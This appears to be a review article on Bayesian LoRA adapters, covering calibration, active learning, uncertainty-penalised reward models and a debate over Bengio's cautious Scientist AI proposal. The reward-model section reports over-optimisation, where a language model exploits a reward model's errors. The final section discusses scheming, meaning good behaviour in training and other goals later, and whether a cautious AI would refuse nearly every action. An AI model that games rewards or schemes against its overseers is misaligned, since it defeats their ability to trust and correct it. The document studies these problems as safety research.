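BLoB's ECE on circuits was 7.9%, compared with 12.3% for temperature scaling. Bayesian methods are meant to have this kind of advantage, but the evidence is weak because each method's results varied by about 3 points between runs. TFB, which adds as much noise as possible to a trained adapter without an unacceptable loss of performance, had an even lower ECE but also the lowest accuracy. Its ECE on familiar formulas was 6.9%, more than double the ordinary adapter's. TFB was probably too cautious on familiar problems, and the same caution happened to lower its ECE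 on the harder ones.

### Noisy medical images

In a second shift test, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an image-reading model with 8 billion parameters on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, such as whether a picture contains the liver. They then added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of up to 128 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. They repeated the evaluation ten times for each of four training seeds because the noise varies.

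Accuracy fell sharply for every method as the noise grew. On the questions each model got wrong at the highest noise level, the MLE and MAP adapters had low predictive entropy, so they remained confident in their mistakes. BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA had much higher entropy, which would have given a doctor using one of them more warning that a reading might be wrong.

However, temperature scaling was again competitive. It raises entropy without estimating anything about the weights, so high entropy alone is not evidence that a posterior has identified the noise. The benchmark reports accuracy, ECE, NLL and a squared-error score, but not AUROC, so it measures generalisation and calibration but not detection.

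### How much training data is there?

WinoGrande has a single test set and training sets of different sizes, each containing the smaller ones. Researchers can therefore compare how useful a posterior is with different amounts of training data. Samplawski and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on four of these training sets.

| Training examples | Accuracy, MLE | Accuracy, BLoB | NLL, MLE | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, BLoB | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
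|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 71.7% | 73.9% | 3.03 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 640 | 76.0% | 77.1% | 2.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 2,558 | 81.3% | 82.6% | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10,234 | 85.9% | 85.0% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

With 160 training examples, BLoB was 2.2 points more accurate than the ordinary adapter and had less than a quarter of its NLL. With 10,234 examples, the methods performed almost the same, though BLoB was slightly less accurate. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce.

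However, the experiment varies both the size of the training set and the number of passes through it. Every run had the benchmark's usual length, which meant 125 passes through the smallest set but only about two through the largest. The ordinary adapter's very high NLL on small sets may come partly from this repetition. That would fit Aitchison's argument about single-epoch training and the benefit Yang and colleagues got from choosing an earlier checkpoint. Stopping each run after the same number of passes, or at its best validation score, would show how much of BLoB's advantage comes from the small dataset itself.

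### The cost of a validation set and of ten samples

In the WinoGrande comparison, temperature scaling had the advantage of a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, 188 times the size of the smallest training set. A team that had these labels would train on them instead, since increasing the training set from 160 to 10,234 examples raised accuracy by 14 points. BLoB and Laplace-LoRA came close to temperature scaling, or beat it, using only the training examples.

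Temperature scaling also left more calibration error than expected with so much validation data. After training on 160 examples, its ECE was 13.2% and BLoB's was 12.6%; after 2,558, they were 10.3% and 6.6%. The validation questions came from WinoGrande's extra-large training set. If they were easier than the test questions, the fitted temperature would have been too low.

Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can work with far fewer labels. Yang and colleagues held out 128 of the 640 examples in WinoGrande-Small, and temperature scaling still came close to Laplace-LoRA. With a fifth of the data held out, the ordinary adapter's accuracy was only slightly lower, falling from 67.4% to 67.0% on WinoGrande-Small, from 78.7% to 77.7% on OpenBookQA and from 66.3% to 64.9% on ARC-Challenge. The two sets of runs also used different checkpoints, so these drops don't isolate the effect of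 holding out data.

The same labels can also be used to choose when to stop training, which improved calibration on MMLU more than the temperature did in the OpenBookQA test. A fair comparison should therefore set a Bayesian method that needs no validation set against a validation set used for both early stopping and tuning the temperature. When even a hundred labels can't be spared for validation, Laplace-LoRA has the clearest case in principle, because its prior can be chosen using the training data alone. Its inconsistent results in later papers weaken that case in practice.

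A Bayesian adapter's main computational burden comes at prediction time. Samplawski and colleagues report that a typical training run took only 5 to 20 minutes, but the ten forward passes needed for prediction made all the sampling methods much slower than an ordinary adapter. None of these methods was significantly faster than the others. Peak memory was about the same as for a single adapter because the benchmark runs the ten samples one after another.

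Laplace-LoRA was slower than an ordinary adapter even though it doesn't sample weights, and its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. Yang and colleagues measured a small memory overhead, but they included only fine-tuning and the collection of curvature information, not the derivatives needed for prediction.

One could reduce compute by training with BLoB or IVON, keeping only the mean weights and fitting a temperature to them, so that each prediction needs only one pass. In the shift test by Wang and colleagues, the mean weights alone gave all of BLoB's average gain in accuracy, and using ten samples lowered the mean NLL only from 1.13 to 1.07. Samplawski and colleagues applied temperature scaling only to the ordinary adapter, so their benchmark does not show whether a fitted temperature could make up the remaining difference in NLL between the mean weights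 and the samples.

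## What does acting on the uncertainty gain?

A Bayesian adapter that is no more accurate than an ordinary one can still lead to better results if someone acts on its uncertainty. A team can withhold uncertain answers, collect labels where the posterior samples disagree, or avoid options whose value is uncertain. The new labels improve the predictor only by adding data. All three uses require the uncertainty to be higher where predictions are less reliable, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

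### Withholding doubtful answers

A hypothetical model gets 70 of 100 shifted questions right, including 54 of the 60 it is least uncertain about, 11 of the next 20 and 5 of the 20 most uncertain. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. The last two columns show the model's score when each right answer earns one point and each mistake loses one point or four points.

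| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Score, mistake costs 1 | Score, mistake costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70 | 30 | 30% | 40 | −50 |
| 80 least uncertain | 80% | 65 | 15 | 19% | 50 | 5 |
| 60 least uncertain | 60% | 54 | 6 | 10% | 48 | 30 |

Withholding 40 of the 100 answers cuts the error rate from 30% to 10% without changing the predictor. It also withholds 16 right answers, so the best coverage depends on how harmful a mistake is. If the uncertainty were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 30% at every coverage.

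When questions have two possible answers, a posterior can change which ones a team withholds at a given coverage, whereas temperature scaling can't. In practice, a team usually sets a threshold on confidence instead of coverage, so calibration matters too. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four and a withheld answer scores zero. Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. A model that is overconfident under shift, with a confidence of 0.9 on every question but only 70 of 100 right, would answer all 100 and score −50.

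High uncertainty on wrong answers is therefore not enough. Samplawski and colleagues tested models on noisy medical scans but plotted entropy only for the questions each model got wrong, so the plot doesn't show how many correct readings a doctor would have had to discard along with the mistakes.

Predictive entropy is a reasonable score for deciding when to abstain, because ambiguous and disputed questions are equally good candidates for withholding an answer. The reason for the uncertainty matters when choosing which questions to label, because the model may learn nothing from a label for an ambiguous question.

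### Choosing which questions to label

In active learning, a team starts with a few labelled examples and uses the model to decide which others to label. Houlsby and colleagues proposed Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) in 2011. It scores each unlabelled input by the mutual information between its label and the model's weights, which equals the predictive entropy minus the expected entropy.

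Suppose two weight settings are equally probable, and for some question one gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. If the label is A, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first setting from 0.5 to 0.9. The entropy over the two settings then falls from 0.693 to 0.325. The drop of 0.368 is the same if the label is not A, and it is the BALD score. If both settings give A a probability of 0.5, either label leaves them equally probable and the score is zero.

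Samplawski and colleagues tested this on SRQA, their set of multiple-choice questions about which formula produced a graph, using an 8-billion-parameter model that takes images as input. They began with ten randomly chosen labelled questions. In each round they trained an adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps, scored 1,000 random questions from the unlabelled pool and added the ten highest-scoring to the training set. For the Bayesian methods they scored questions with BALD, which measures disagreement between different settings of the weights. The MLE and MAP adapters and temperature scaling have only one setting, so for these they used predictive entropy.

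All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA had a lower NLL than the point estimates. ScalaBL did especially well, deep ensembles and TFB also did well, and BLoB was about level with Monte Carlo dropout. On the full SRQA training set of 10,000 questions, however, the ordinary adapter beat ScalaBL. Samplawski and colleagues suggest that ScalaBL's small subspace provides useful regularisation when there are few labels.

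They suspect that Laplace-LoRA did worse because a small training set gives a poor estimate of the curvature. The formula supports this, since ten questions with four options each can give the exact Fisher matrix at most 30 directions of non-zero curvature, in an adapter with millions of weights. In every other direction the variance is the prior's, so the scores may depend more on the width of the prior than on anything the model has learned.

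The experiment is stronger evidence for Bayesian adapters than the usual calibration tests, but it doesn't separate two possible advantages. The Bayesian methods may have chosen more useful questions, or they may have predicted better from a tiny training set, as BLoB did on small versions of WinoGrande. Training every method on the same randomly chosen questions would show the difference. Temperature scaling suits this setting poorly because it needs labelled validation data, and SRQA's validation set has 1,000 labelled questions, as many as 100 rounds of active learning would collect.

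### Penalising uncertain rewards

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model that assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ given a prompt $x$. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, usually by assuming that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model generates $n$ responses and the reward model is used to pick the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the scores to train the language model itself.

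Both procedures create their own distribution shift. The more responses they search, the more likely they are to find one that the reward model overrates, and such responses tend to be unlike its training data. The result is over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality falls. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example from a language model trained for too long against a reward model. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the language model repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this response 7.1, while a larger model standing in for human judgment scored it −0.9.

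Yang and colleagues fitted a Laplace posterior to the reward model's LoRA adapter after training. Each response then has a Gaussian distribution over rewards, centred on the original score, with a variance $\Lambda(x, y)$ that should grow away from the training data. They subtracted a penalty for the uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - k\,\Lambda(x, y)$$

In a second version, the penalty was $k\sqrt{\Lambda}$, where $\Lambda$ is the variance of the reward. For example, if a familiar response has a score of 1.0 and a variance of 0.04, and a strange one has a score of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, then with $k = 0.5$ the penalised rewards are 0.9 and 0.75, so the familiar response ranks higher. Without the penalty, the posterior would not change the ranking, because the mean of each reward is still the original score.

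The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, both to label the training pairs for a 70-million-parameter reward model and to score the chosen responses later. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary small reward model, the gold score rose at first and then fell as $n$ grew. The Laplace penalty reduced this over-optimisation. Both versions of the penalty worked about equally well, though the variance version may have done slightly better.

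An ensemble of reward models also did significantly better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Yang and colleagues' ensemble averaged its members' rewards, and the combined method penalised only the Laplace variance within each member. Neither penalised disagreement between members, although Coste and colleagues had already done so. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Laplace variance or disagreement works better as a penalty.

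### Why uncertainty should count against a response

The penalty does not follow from Bayes' rule. If the posterior were right, choosing the response with the highest mean reward would maximise expected quality, however many responses were compared. A penalty that raises average quality must therefore be correcting errors in the means. Otherwise, it reflects an aversion to risk, which is not part of Bayes' rule.

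Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, make a similar point with a formula. They start from the usual RLHF objective, in which a coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting point. A standard Bayesian reading of this objective treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal. Averaging that probability over a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ gives an effective reward of

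$$\tilde r = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

so uncertainty makes a response more attractive. To get a minus sign, they let an imaginary adversary choose the reward distribution, at a cost of $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the posterior. The worst case is then $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the penalty with $k = 0.5$ from the example above. The Bayesian version would instead raise the strange response from 1.5 to 2.625.

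The same worst-case calculation covers ensembles. A very large $\beta$ gives the average of the members' rewards, a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest reward of any member, and the Gaussian case gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. A Laplace posterior and an ensemble therefore estimate $\sigma^2$ in different ways for the same formula. A five-member ensemble estimates it with a relative error of about 71%, even if the members are independent draws from the right distribution. A Bayesian last layer avoids this sampling error, but its variance may still be badly calibrated.

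Other recent comparisons give neither approach a clear lead. *RewardUQ* (2026) evaluates ensembles and Bayesian methods for reward models within one framework, and finds that the model's size and starting point affect performance most. It suggests that most earlier work could have done better by starting from a model already tuned to score responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests reward models with a form of abstention, measuring each one only on the half of the samples where it is most confident. Dropout and deep ensembles generally beat a random choice of samples, but not consistently across datasets and measures.

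*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the same form of penalty for best-of-$n$ sampling on mathematics and reasoning problems, and treats the choice of uncertainty estimate as the open question. Any estimate will fail if it is low for responses that the reward model overrates.

Evidence from active learning suggests that acting on uncertainty does not always help. Human comparisons are expensive, so *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a last-layer Laplace approximation, over about 512 parameters, to choose which comparisons to request. Gleave and Irving tried a similar idea in 2022 with ensembles of reward models, but according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), choosing comparisons by the ensemble's uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random, and the uncertainty was only weakly related to the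 model's errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the ensemble members being similar, since they all came from one pretrained language model. Adapters on a single frozen model have the same weakness.

### Sampling weights while generating text

When a model writes out its reasoning, a team can combine its final answers instead of averaging probabilities. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and took a majority vote over the final numbers in 32 solutions to each problem. With the AdamW adapter or the mean of the IVON posterior, one set of weights generated all 32 solutions. For the full posterior, they sampled four sets of weights from it and generated eight solutions with each. If one set leads to the same misreading of a problem in all eight of its solutions, the solutions from the other three sets can outvote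 it.

| Weights used | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 66.87% |
| IVON, mean weights | 68.31% |
| IVON, four samples | 68.69% |

Most of the gain again came from training with IVON. Sampling the weights added 0.38 points, or about five of the 1,319 test problems, which is too few to distinguish from chance. With 512 solutions from 64 sets of weights, the gain reached 3.7%, so the posterior may matter more when the model makes many attempts. On Conala, a test of writing Python code, the ordinary adapter scored slightly higher on two of the four measures.

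Cong and colleagues also found pruning essential to these results. Before sampling, they set to zero the 10% of adapter weights with the highest posterior variance. They suspect that sampling such uncertain weights can damage the model. Exact Bayesian averaging would keep those weights and let them vary, so the gain came partly from departing from the posterior.

### The dispute among AI safety researchers

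Some AI safety researchers think the most important use of uncertainty is to detect when the training data leave a goal or reward underdetermined. People can give only limited feedback, so several reward functions may fit it equally well but lead to different actions in a new situation. A system that kept all of these functions could detect such differences, which a single learned reward function would not reveal, and act cautiously.

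In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes a way for an AI to act cautiously when it is uncertain about harm. His main concern is a highly capable AI that makes confidently wrong predictions about harm. His proposed AI would represent many hypotheses, each in proportion to its posterior probability, and reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. This rule blocks every action that the true hypothesis predicts would cause major harm, as long as that hypothesis is among the plausible ones.

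Replies in the online discussion *Bengio's Alignment Proposal* questioned nearly every step of the proposal. One objection was that the rule could paralyse the AI, since some plausible hypothesis will predict harm from almost any action. A commenter proposed a milder version that computes the expected harm of an action and refers it to people if the harm is too high. Another argued that an indecisive early system would still be useful for inventing technology, as long as nobody put it in charge of an emergency, but worried that its operators would keep reducing its caution until it acted.

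A commenter also objected that an ordinary ensemble would do nearly as well. They argued that training $N$ networks from different starting points is close to drawing $N$ samples from the posterior, so the two methods can disagree much only about hypotheses with a probability below about $1/N$. If a hypothesis that predicts harm has a posterior probability of 1%, ten independent samples will miss it 90% of the time. A defender replied that an explicit posterior would help with such unlikely hypotheses, because one could choose how improbable a hypothesis must be before ignoring it, and change that threshold with the stakes.

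The critic doubted that such fine resolution would be usable. A hypothesis such as "harm occurs whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on" might well have a probability above 1%, and it would raise an alarm in exactly the cases where people need the AI's judgment. The premise that ensembles sample the posterior is also doubtful, but practical Bayesian methods have not done clearly better. Another commenter recalled that a 2021 attempt at Bayesian logistic regression on a large language model's features had not improved on ensembling for the tasks tried.

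The deepest disagreement is over whether uncertainty addresses alignment at all. A commenter pointed out that being Bayesian would not prevent a network from learning to behave well in training and pursue something else later, which researchers call scheming. Such a network could assign high confidence to an action being safe, and nothing in the training data would distinguish a correct output from a false one. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out, even where people can't check. Several commenters thought Bengio's plan would have to solve ELK first, for instance by making the AI's hypotheses readable to people, and that a large Bayesian network is no easier to read than an ordinary one.

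A defender suggested getting around ELK by learning a posterior over models of what counts as harm and acting cautiously with respect to all of them. The right model would only need to be somewhere in the set. The reply was that the set is hard to specify. If it includes every possible definition of harm, the AI is safe but useless, and a narrower set may leave out the right one.

The reward-model experiments address only part of this dispute, because they did not test a model whose outputs conceal what it has learned. They show that a penalty on uncertainty can reduce over-optimisation when a reward model is wrong because it was trained on too little relevant data. Rob Wiblin writes in his introduction to a 2026 interview with Bengio that the biggest practical objection to Bengio's design used to be that people want agents, and the original version was not one. Since the discussion, Bengio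 has extended the design to agents, and he believes that it keeps its safety guarantees. Critics expect the design to be less solid in practice and fear that it will arrive too late.
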